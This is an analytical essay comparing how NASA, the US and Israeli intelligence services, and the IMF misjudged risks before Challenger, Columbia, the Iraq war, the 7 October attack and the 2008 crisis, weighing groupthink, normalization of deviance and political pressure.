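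That evening, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission later reconstructed the discussion from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit the night before a launch, which he said might mean waiting until April.

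Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again but gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its staff had found themselves trying to prove the motor would fail, and could not.

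When the teleconference resumed, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Neither he nor Mulloy told the officials responsible for the launch about Thiokol's objections. According to the Commission's figures, the joints were at 31°F when Challenger took off the next morning.

### The flights missing from the comparison

In discussing temperature that night, the participants considered only flights on which the rings had suffered damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. Four of these had launched with the joints at 63°F or below and three at 70°F or above, so cold seemed to make little difference. Someone pointed out that gas had got past a ring at 75°F as well as at 53°F. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

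| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the warmer flights provides no evidence because its boosters were lost at sea. If we leave it out and assume that temperature makes no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. The higher pressure in the leak test doesn't explain the pattern. Of the 15 flights after Marshall raised the pressure for these joints, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warmer ones did. However, the pattern is much weaker if we include nozzle joints, which were damaged in both warm and cold weather. Ten of the 20 warmer flights then had damage.

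Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for not drawing a simple graph of damage against temperature, which he thought would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not know the temperatures for all the earlier launches and had asked for the data but not received it. They add that Tufte's graph mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and in his testimony to the Commission he mentioned asking for data on how cold rubber behaves, not for launch temperatures. But the engineers had only about six hours between learning of the forecast and presenting their case.

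NASA and Thiokol also had a year after the cold launch of January 1985 to make the comparison, and the Commission found that neither had done so. Their reviews probably discouraged it. Before each flight, managers asked whether any recent damage was within past experience, which gave nobody a reason to bring up flights without damage.

### Three explanations

The evidence that would support each of the main explanations is different.

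| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Managers knowingly took the risk to keep to the schedule | signs that they thought the launch was dangerous and went ahead anyway |
| Groupthink | a close group whose members suppressed their doubts to stay united |
| Normalization of deviance, with structural secrecy | years of sincere reasons for accepting each new problem, and warnings that faded on their way up the hierarchy although nobody meant to hide them |

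The first explanation was at least part of the early official one. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. These are very different charges, because if managers should have known but didn't, they had misunderstood their situation.

There is good evidence of pressure to launch. Mulloy worried about waiting until April, and the Commission found that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". According to GlobalSpec, Boisjoly wrote in his notebook after the decision that he sincerely hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. His note is strong evidence of his own fears at the time, but not of the managers' beliefs.

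Hardy's behaviour does not look like a deliberate gamble, since he left Thiokol free to stop the launch. NASA had also halted flights to fix faults it considered dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Lund is harder to defend, because he reversed his advice within an hour. Mason testified that the managers had learned during their private discussion that rings with 0.125 inches cut out of them still sealed in tests. But Mulloy said those tests were not done in the cold, so they did not answer the engineers' objection.

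*Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) applies Janis's theory of groupthink to both shuttle losses. The silence at the end of the teleconference looks like self-censorship, but the theory fits less well with the fact that the participants belonged to two organisations and some had argued openly for two hours. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official account of the later loss, gives other reasons for the silence. Thiokol's engineers testified that their managers' authority intimidated them, that they were used to leaving decisions to managers, and that they lacked the figures to object further. Groupthink in one meeting also could not explain why NASA had accepted the damage for years beforehand.

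The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed the third explanation, normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find misconduct, but concluded from NASA's records that its staff had largely followed the rules and that the disaster was a mistake. Her term refers to the gradual process by which an organisation comes to treat warning signs as acceptable. Her chapter in *NASA Cultures* describes how this process made warnings hard to recognise. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that engineers thought unlikely to recur, such as record cold in Florida. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

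Structural secrecy is her term for the way an organisation's layers and procedures keep information from those who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. After the cold launch of January 1985, for example, Mulloy took part in a review at Marshall with an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern. At the top-level review, a single chart covered the issue and did not mention temperature.

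Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, gave evidence that complicates Vaughan's picture of managers following rules. While his colleagues conferred in Utah, he argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even in hours of extreme cold. Mulloy was following a rule, but he read it in a way that allowed the launch. An admirer of Vaughan's book writes in the blog post *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) that McDonald's memoir somewhat changed their understanding of the disaster.

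Structural secrecy is also hard to tell from deliberate secrecy. Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to tell his superiors about Thiokol's concerns, and the Commission was troubled by what seemed to be a habit at Marshall of keeping serious problems in-house. A manager may keep quiet because he thinks a problem is solved or because his superiors might stop the launch, and the records would look much the same either way.

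Vaughan accepts that pressure mattered. She argues that it shaped what NASA's staff thought was normal, so they did not see themselves as gambling. The documents support this well for the years before 1986, when managers repeatedly recorded technical reasons for flying, but less well for the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers advised against flying and its managers overruled them after NASA, their customer, objected.

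### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but NASA had always expected to replace some heat-resistant tiles between flights, so when foam damaged tiles on the first shuttle mission, staff treated it as a maintenance problem. They later called such strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit part of a booster, but managers classified this as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank. They postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

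Engineers learned of the strike on Columbia the day after launch and wanted pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled one request to the Defense Department and apologised that it had not gone through "proper channels". They asked the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for images, although the team needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. Engineers at Boeing, a contractor, used a computer model to estimate the damage, though the impact was 400 times outside the range in which the model had been validated. The team reported that the result was uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainty when summarising the result for those in charge.

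In chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the losses of Challenger and Columbia, which differed in some ways. The Rogers Commission had noted that nobody invited safety staff to the Challenger teleconference. Safety staff did attend the meetings about Columbia, but they only listened and agreed. News of the foam strike also spread much more widely than the concerns about cold had. But the Board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one about O-rings.

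NASA had reorganised after Challenger, but managers later undid many of the changes and cut safety staff to save money. Launch schedules were still tight, and NASA still had no systematic way to spot trends in its problems. The Board thought the reforms had made people more confident that the shuttle was safe.

The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, makes it less plausible that a few reckless managers were the whole problem in 1986. It is less helpful for separating the effect of normalization from that of schedule pressure, because NASA was under schedule pressure both times. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, was also due to help manage the next launch and wanted to avoid delaying it. The Board's chapter is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan largely wrote it.

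The chapter also overstates one of the parallels. The Board wrote that NASA had downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to a less serious category before the Challenger accident. According to the Rogers Commission's records, NASA instead moved the joint from a less serious category to Criticality 1 in 1982, although some documents kept using the old label.

Forty years after Challenger, Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan still rejects the idea of "amoral, calculating managers". She says members of the Rogers Commission misread NASA's decisions because they did not understand its technical language. She also recalls a lunch with NASA staff after the Columbia report, where one woman burst into tears and said she couldn't believe they had done it again.

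### What kind of failure it was

The Rogers Commission thought the launch of Challenger would have been highly unlikely if the officials responsible had known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. He said this after the disaster, but it is plausible. For officials like him, the failure resembles that of the water company, whose planners never saw the nitrate figures.

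Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' case that night, and some managers knew that foam had hit Columbia, so missing information doesn't explain their decisions. They had many of the important facts, but NASA had already classified O-ring damage as an acceptable risk and foam strikes as a maintenance issue, which made both look harmless. NASA normally required proof that it was safe to fly, but because of these classifications, engineers who wanted to reopen either problem had to prove that it was dangerous. The engineers lacked the data to do so, partly because NASA had not thought either problem serious enough to pay for the necessary tests.

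## Why do intelligence services misjudge threats they have evidence about?

Like NASA's engineers, intelligence analysts work from incomplete and ambiguous evidence, but some of their evidence comes from people trying to mislead them. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such programmes, only some munitions from before 1991. In October 2023, Israeli intelligence did not expect Hamas to invade southern Israel, although it had obtained a copy of the invasion plan more than a year earlier. These were opposite errors, but in both cases analysts interpreted new evidence to fit what they already believed.

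Israelis call a fixed belief of this kind a *conceptzia*, a term they associate with the war of October 1973. Jones and Pinfold (2025) explain in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that Israel expected Egypt to need at least another decade to become strong enough for war. When Egyptian troops gathered along the Suez Canal, Israeli military intelligence thought they were there for an exercise. A junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was cover for an attack. His superiors did not pass them on, and Egypt attacked days later.

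### The estimate of October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by all American intelligence agencies. Senate Democrats asked for one on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. Three of its main judgements show how the agencies went wrong.

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes. In 2001, Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a very strong alloy. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy said the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and closely matched those Iraq already used in artillery rockets. Most agencies sided with the CIA. The Department of Energy's dissent was recorded in the estimate, but it still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the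 State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence for that was inadequate. After the war, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

The judgement that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came mainly from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on such factories and that they were built into lorries. American analysts received his claims second-hand and could not question him. In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. CIA staff argued about the warning, but George Tenet, the agency's director, later said it never reached him. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the lorries to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports the following year.

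The third judgement was that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical weapons, probably between 100 and 500 tonnes. Iraq had used such weapons in the 1980s and said it had since destroyed them, but it could not prove this to UN inspectors, who left in 1998. Analysts assumed that whatever Iraq could not account for still existed. They also saw satellite pictures of tanker lorries at ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was making more. In fact, Iraq had secretly destroyed nearly all its stocks in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction. Activity at the depots seemed to increase partly because American satellites had started photographing them more often.

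### What the inquiries blamed

The Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most key judgements in the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes were overstated or unsupported by the underlying evidence. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and called this "group think". The presumption led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to play down evidence against it. They also built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty.

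The Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed, concluded in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It emphasised ordinary professional failings. The agencies had collected little good information, had not properly checked the informant code-named Curveball, and had not told policymakers how weak the evidence was.

In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, a review for the head of American intelligence, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reached similar conclusions. They were former senior intelligence officers and may have been sympathetic to the people they were judging, but their findings were critical. Analysts relied mostly on information from before late 1998. Clandestine reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought several people had confirmed a claim when only one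 had made it. At about the time of the estimate, an intelligence centre published a detailed list of what it did not know about Iraq's weapons programmes, but the gaps did not lead anyone to doubt that the programmes existed.

Kerr and colleagues also found that weapons specialists and specialists in Iraqi politics worked largely apart. The weapons analysts could not explain why Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, kept obstructing inspectors if he had nothing to hide. One explanation that emerged after the war was that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. The question was partly political, so specialists in Iraqi politics were better placed to guess this, though they might still have missed it.

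"Correlated error" describes most of this better than "groupthink" does, because the agencies shared a history, old data and some unreliable sources. The committee did not show that the agencies met Janis's demanding standard for diagnosing groupthink. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for decades, pointed out that Janis's theory concerns small groups whose members meet face to face and want to preserve their bond. The analysts assessing Iraq worked for several large agencies that argued with one another, and two of those agencies put their dissent in writing.

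### Was the conclusion reasonable?

Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts' main inference, that Iraq was hiding weapons, was wrong but plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, and had obstructed inspectors despite the great harm to his country. It was more natural to infer that he was hiding weapons than that he had destroyed them and would risk an invasion instead of proving it. Jervis found many faults in the analysts' methods, but he thought better methods would have made them less confident rather than led them to the opposite conclusion.

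An example with invented numbers illustrates his point. Suppose Iraq's history alone made the odds 4 to 1 that it still had weapons programmes. Analysts then treated the tubes, Curveball's reports and the tanker lorries as three separate pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, which brought them to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97 per cent. If they had recognised that all three were worthless, the odds would have returned to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. They should also have asked what they would expect to see if the programmes did not exist. If years of finding no direct evidence were twice as likely in that case, the odds would fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Good analysts would still have thought Iraq probably had the programmes, but a president could not have called it certain.

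The argument depends on the starting odds. If they were even instead of 4 to 1, the same corrections would leave a probability of only 33 per cent. Saddam's record was a good reason to suspect him, but it was old, and the analysts had little recent information to update it.

The lack of evidence was also hard to interpret because Iraq might have been hiding its weapons. Kerr and colleagues point out that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the absence of dangerous activity in a country whose rulers are secretive and devious. This is true, but finding nothing should still change analysts' opinions slightly. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and searched hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The American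 agencies did not revise their estimate before the invasion. Jervis's defence works better for what they believed in October 2002 than for their failure to reconsider it over the next five months.

### How much did political pressure matter?

Neither official inquiry found evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements about weapons, though some Democrats on the Senate committee thought its report played down the pressure. The Robb-Silberman commission accepted that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

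Jervis also thought that political pressure explained little. His main evidence was that the White House wanted the CIA to link Saddam to terrorism, and the CIA refused. Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, threatened to resign over it. Jervis argued that if analysts had been telling the government what it wanted to hear, they would have done so on terrorism too.

The political scientist Daniel Nexon rejects this inference in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). He argues that officials are more likely to threaten to resign over a dispute they think they can win. Analysts could therefore have resisted on terrorism and still given way on weapons. This is a good objection to Jervis's argument, but it isn't evidence that analysts gave way.

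Nexon also quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, who gives some reasons to suspect that politics mattered. In 2001, the agencies' main public statement on threats to the United States did not mention Iraqi nuclear weapons, even as a possibility, or chemical or biological stockpiles. The government began its public campaign for war before the agencies wrote the estimate, and neither President Bush nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. If Pillar is right, the estimate did little to cause the war, and the people who wrote it knew which conclusion the government preferred.

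However, the agencies had begun to take Iraq's biological weapons more seriously in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball. Israeli intelligence also misjudged Iraq's weapons. Jones and Pinfold report that an Israeli parliamentary inquiry blamed a narrowly military outlook and weak political analysis, much as Kerr and colleagues did in the United States. The Israeli error is not fully independent of the American one, because intelligence services share reports, but it is hard to attribute to pressure from the White House. Pressure probably did more to make analysts sound certain and discourage them from looking again than to create the belief that Iraq had weapons.

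### The belief that Hamas did not want a war

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel early on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The Israeli army published its own inquiries into the failure in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes the summary, in which the army blamed an incorrect assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war".

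Several other beliefs supported this one, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. The army thought that the border fence would stop an invasion, that rockets were the main threat from Gaza, and that intelligence would give early warning of anything worse. It also thought it had deterred Hamas in a short war in 2021, but Hamas came out more confident. The inquiry found no meaningful attempt over the years to question these beliefs, although military intelligence had kept a devil's-advocate unit since the 1973 war.

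Hamas encouraged the mistake. Jones and Pinfold think its members probably knew that Israel was listening to their phones and said what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. The army's inquiry concluded that Hamas had negotiated for better living conditions in Gaza partly to look uninterested in war. Such evidence would have misled even careful analysts, because Hamas produced it to deceive them.

The belief also suited Israel's government. Jones and Pinfold argue that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to contain Hamas rather than remove it, because a divided Palestinian leadership made a Palestinian state less likely. They say that intelligence officers absorbed this priority and censored themselves. Netanyahu denies that this was his strategy. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph suspects that senior officers feared for their jobs if they contradicted him. But at least some senior officers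 seem to have held the belief sincerely. In a public talk in 2022, Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, said he expected the quiet that followed the 2021 war to last five years, though he acknowledged that his role was "to always doubt something".

### The plan and the people who took it seriously

Zitun writes in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that Hamas's invasion plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", first reached Israeli intelligence in 2018. Analysts dismissed it as unrealistic. A more detailed version arrived in 2022, and they treated it as an aspiration. DW reports that military planners thought Hamas might enter through up to eight points on the border, but the attackers used more than 60 routes.

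The plan was easier to dismiss because an invasion seemed far-fetched to almost everyone. The makers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover soldiers, rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the fence. Hamas had produced its own series, with scenes much like the later attack.

Some junior staff disagreed. Young women conscripts along the border watched Gaza through surveillance cameras. In the summer of 2023, they saw Hamas fighters openly practising attacks on models of tanks and border posts. One observer, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training near the fence. Jones and Pinfold say that higher-ranking officers thought the exercises were meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale. The senior intelligence officer at Southern Command, which was responsible for Gaza, dismissed the reports as alarmist.

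A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence, came closest to the truth. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email that the sergeant, known only as "V", sent to senior intelligence officers a week or two before the attack. V wrote that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper and that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

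Jones and Pinfold suggest that commanders may have ignored the border observers because they were young women of low rank, but advise against putting too much weight on this. Officers also dismissed the plan written by Hamas's own commanders, which supports this caution. Rank may still have affected who could reopen the question. V and the observers could write reports but could not move soldiers or order a new assessment.

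### The last night

In the hours before the Hamas attack, military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found an innocent explanation for each. For example, they thought Hamas might be taking precautions because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel was considering assassinating Hamas's leaders. Similar signs had appeared before without an attack, and officers also found the unusual quiet on the border that Friday reassuring.

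One of the signs was that Hamas members had switched on 45 Israeli SIM cards, according to findings by the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service (Michigan Public, 2025). Shin Bet agents discounted this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. But The Jerusalem Post reports that the army later learned, from captured documents and prisoners, that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. If the earlier SIM cards were connected with the October 2022 plan, the agents were reassured by a near miss. NASA had been falsely reassured in the same way when damaged shuttles returned safely.

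At 3:03 a.m., more than three hours before the attack, the Shin Bet told other security agencies that the cards and other signs together might point to an offensive. It sent a small team south. After overnight discussions, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and the head of Southern Command decided not to raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, of whom Hamas killed 157.

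Suppose that on any given night the odds against an invasion are 1,000 to 1, and that each warning sign is twice as likely before an invasion as on an ordinary night. After one sign, the odds are still 500 to 1 against. After five independent signs, they are about 31 to 1, or a 3 per cent chance. The real signs were not independent, because one fear of assassination could have explained several of them, so the true chance may have been lower. But a commander could have reason to wake his troops without thinking an invasion likely. The officers looked for the most probable explanation of each sign, when what mattered was whether the danger was great enough to justify a precaution.

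Raising the alert level was risky because Hamas might have noticed and worked out how Israel was watching it. The army's investigators concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without revealing their sources. They also found that several senior officers had only part of the information, and thought an alert would probably have followed if one authority had seen all of it. That second judgment is plausible but far from certain, because the investigators knew what had happened next, and officers who could explain away five signs separately might also have explained them away together.

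### Who investigated, and what they dispute

Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, counts 77 reports by 238 investigators in the army's inquiries of February 2025. Halevi, who had commanded the army during the attack, was in charge of the inquiries, and critics complained that he was in effect investigating himself. His successor, Eyal Zamir, appointed a committee of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, to assess the results. Turgeman was also partly an insider, since he had led Southern Command during the Gaza war of 2014.

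The Turgeman committee reported in November 2025. It reviewed 25 of the inquiries and judged only ten fully satisfactory, according to The Jewish Chronicle. i24NEWS reports that the army had never examined how it handled intelligence in the years before the attack, including the Jericho Wall plan. Another army committee then investigated the plan. *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025) reports that Zamir dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others, although the Turgeman committee had drawn no conclusions about individuals.

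The inquiries disagree about whether Israel lacked information. The February inquiry into the last night described the army as "deaf and blind" because Unit 8200 had followed Hamas's leaders rather than its ordinary fighters. The Turgeman committee found that army units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", as quoted by Seed Daily. Both can be right, since Israel had the plan but could not follow the fighters who were about to carry it out. The Turgeman finding is more serious because it means better surveillance alone would not have solved the problem.

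Accounts also differ on when the army obtained the detailed version of the plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* implies about May 2022, while All Israel News gives August. More importantly, intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure belonged to Israel as a whole, because nobody in the army, the Shin Bet or the government had considered a mass invasion. But V had considered one, as had anyone who read the plan carefully. Jones and Pinfold say there is no evidence that politicians had been told of the plan, so blaming the whole country may be too kind to the intelligence services.

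An unofficial civilian inquiry investigated the government, which the army had not done. JNS reports that the inquiry accused political leaders of arrogance and of strengthening Hamas by allowing money to reach it. After the 1973 war, Israel had an independent state commission, led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In early December 2026, it still had no equivalent for the 2023 Hamas attack, more than three years after it. Netanyahu had long opposed such a commission and wanted politicians to appoint the members of any inquiry.

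A general election in October 2026 made a commission more likely. On 25 November, the new parliament voted by 65 to 50 to advance a bill to create one, but the bill still had to pass three more votes to become law, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reports that on 4 December Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state commission, if both sides agreed on the judge. Two days later, Gadi Eisenkot, who had promised an inquiry during the campaign, told Israel's president that he had formed a government, which still needed parliament's approval. Eisenkot led the army from 2015 to early 2019, so a thorough commission would have to examine his decisions too.

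### Where the correct view stopped

| | Iraq, 2002 | Gaza, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was closest to the truth | centrifuge specialists, on the tubes; German and some CIA officers, on Curveball | Sergeant V; border observers |
| Where their view stopped | in a written dissent; inside the CIA | with mid-level and senior intelligence officers |
| How the fixed belief absorbed contrary evidence | finding no weapons meant that Iraq was hiding them | preparations were only training, and quiet meant that Hamas was deterred |

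The Israeli case is a clearer example of group epistemic failure. V had connected the plan with what Hamas was doing, the observers had seen the training, and the Shin Bet had noticed the SIM cards. If these people had pooled their evidence with the commanders and everyone had weighed it fairly, they would probably at least have strengthened the border, even without knowing the date of the attack.

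No agency had the whole truth about Iraq's weapons. The centrifuge specialists were right about the tubes but still thought Iraq had a nuclear programme, and the people who doubted Curveball had no evidence that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. Pooling what everyone knew would have removed much of the support for the estimate, but it would not have revealed that the weapons were gone. The agencies were mainly overconfident, at least until the inspectors began to report that they had found no weapons.

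Taking weak warnings more seriously would have helped Israel in 2023, but it would have made the American error about Iraq worse, because Curveball's reports and the aluminium tubes were weak warnings too. Both services would have done better to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong. American analysts would have noticed that they had no recent direct evidence of weapons, and Israeli analysts would have noticed that Hamas was practising the attack described in its plan.

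## Why did expert bodies fail to prepare for the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and British health planners both prepared for a disaster, but the IMF expected a collapse of the dollar before the 2008 financial crisis, and the planners expected influenza before Covid-19. Both had well-qualified experts and years to prepare, and no enemy was deceiving them.

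### What the Fund told its members

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) belongs to its member governments, and one of its main jobs is to monitor their economies and warn them of danger. American house prices peaked in 2006, and by mid-2007 rising defaults on risky mortgages were causing losses at funds and lenders in the United States and Europe. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the world was in its worst economic crisis since the 1930s.

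*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner, 2011) examines the years 2004 to 2007. Lamdany and Wagner led the investigation for the IMF's evaluation office, which works independently of the Fund's management. They asked whether the Fund had noticed the risks that made a crisis possible and told anyone about them, but did not expect it to have predicted the crisis. Their team read internal and published documents, interviewed staff and officials, held focus groups and workshops, and treated agreement between sources as confirmation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone they interviewed knew about the crisis and had probably heard the same explanations for it. The documents are better evidence because the people who wrote them did not know what was coming.

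The IMF's documents from before the 2008 crisis are very optimistic. In April 2006, the Fund's main economic report described the world as in the "midst of an extraordinary purple patch". A year later, the Fund judged that the risks had declined. It praised the United States for regulating finance lightly and advised other rich countries to do the same. It told Canada that Canada's conservative banks earned less than American ones. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found much the same optimism in confidential discussions, so the Fund was not simply trying to keep markets calm.

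Before the 2008 crisis, the International Monetary Fund warned about the United States' heavy borrowing from abroad. It feared that foreigners would suddenly stop lending and the dollar would crash. Instead, investors bought dollars for safety when the crisis came. The fear of a dollar crash had also influenced the Fund's checks on the financial systems of rich countries. Most of these checks ignored global risks, and those that considered them tested the effects of a falling dollar.

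### Warnings without consequences

In August 2005, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, spoke to central bankers at their annual Jackson Hole conference. He argued that new financial products might have made the system more fragile, that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. He said this was unlikely but would be very costly. Several prominent economists heavily criticised the speech, according to the Atlantic Council. The Fund published the speech on its website but did not change its work programme or main reports.

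Others inside the Fund were worried too. A member of its board called the good times of spring 2005 "the calm before the storm". In 2006, a team of the Fund's financial experts described how a fall in American house prices might spread losses to banks in several countries, but nobody followed this up. Most staff who reviewed a 2006 report on financial stability were not convinced by its claim that innovation was making banks more resilient. The outside economists Robert Shiller and Nouriel Roubini also warned of a housing crash, and Roubini did so in a lecture at the Fund.

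The evaluators picked out these warnings after the event, and a similar search would have found warnings of many disasters that never happened. Rajan's warning is harder to dismiss because of his position. The evaluators heard several reasons why his colleagues did not pursue it. Most had thought the danger improbable, which is a poor reason because Rajan had also called it improbable and argued that it deserved attention anyway. Some had objected to his taking the lead on finance. It was also unclear who should follow up.

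### Five causes

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office named many causes, of which these were the most important.

| Cause | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Groupthink | staff shared the belief that markets would discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have crises |
| Intellectual capture | staff deferred to the central banks of rich countries, which had more data and many highly qualified economists |
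| Models without finance | the standard models included money and asset markets in only a rudimentary way |
| Separate departments | almost half of the economists surveyed in the departments covering individual countries seldom or never used the Fund's own financial stability report |
| Fear of powerful members | staff doubted that managers would support them against large countries, and some thought strong dissent could "ruin one's career" |

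The gap in the models made it hard for economists to see that falling house prices might cause banks to fail, cut their lending and force other banks to sell assets at a loss. Economists could use the models to work out that people would spend less if their houses lost value, and the Fund's economists worried about house prices almost entirely for that reason. In 2009, Olivier Blanchard, by then the Fund's chief economist, admitted that until recently he had thought banks and other lenders mattered relatively little to booms and recessions. Most of his profession had made the same mistake, so hiring many more economists might not have corrected it.

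### Groupthink or deference?

The evaluators cited Janis but used "groupthink" for any tendency of a cohesive group not to question its shared assumptions. In Janis's theory, members stop thinking critically because they want to agree. The evaluators showed that most staff shared a belief, but not that they held it for the sake of harmony, and the open objections from board members and reviewers count against this. In the IMF's *Staff Response* (2011), the staff fairly objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation".

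The IMF warned emerging economies much more readily than rich ones, but this is consistent with both a fear of powerful members and a sincere belief that rich countries were safe. Comparisons among rich countries are better evidence. The unit that covered both Britain and Ireland raised concerns about Irish banks' exposure to an overheated property market, but did not raise the same concerns about British banks. Staff also questioned how much Switzerland's two largest banks had borrowed. Economists with similar training could evidently see these risks, and were more willing to discuss them with smaller countries.

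Weak analysis explains the International Monetary Fund's misjudgment of Iceland better than deference does, because nobody at the Fund had reason to fear Iceland. Iceland's banks grew from about the size of its annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size, yet in 2007 the Fund called the country's prospects "enviable". A 2006 assessment of Ireland also concluded that the outlook for the financial system was positive.

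In a VoxEU article written in a personal capacity, Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, puts more of the blame on American influence. The United States refused the Fund's repeated requests to assess its financial system. But an assessment might have been as reassuring as Britain's 2006 follow-up assessment, in which the Fund's team called the British banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". Staff also told the evaluators that the United States had not openly pressed them to change their message, although some other large countries had. One said of the largest members that "you're owned by these governments", so staff may have censored themselves without being asked.

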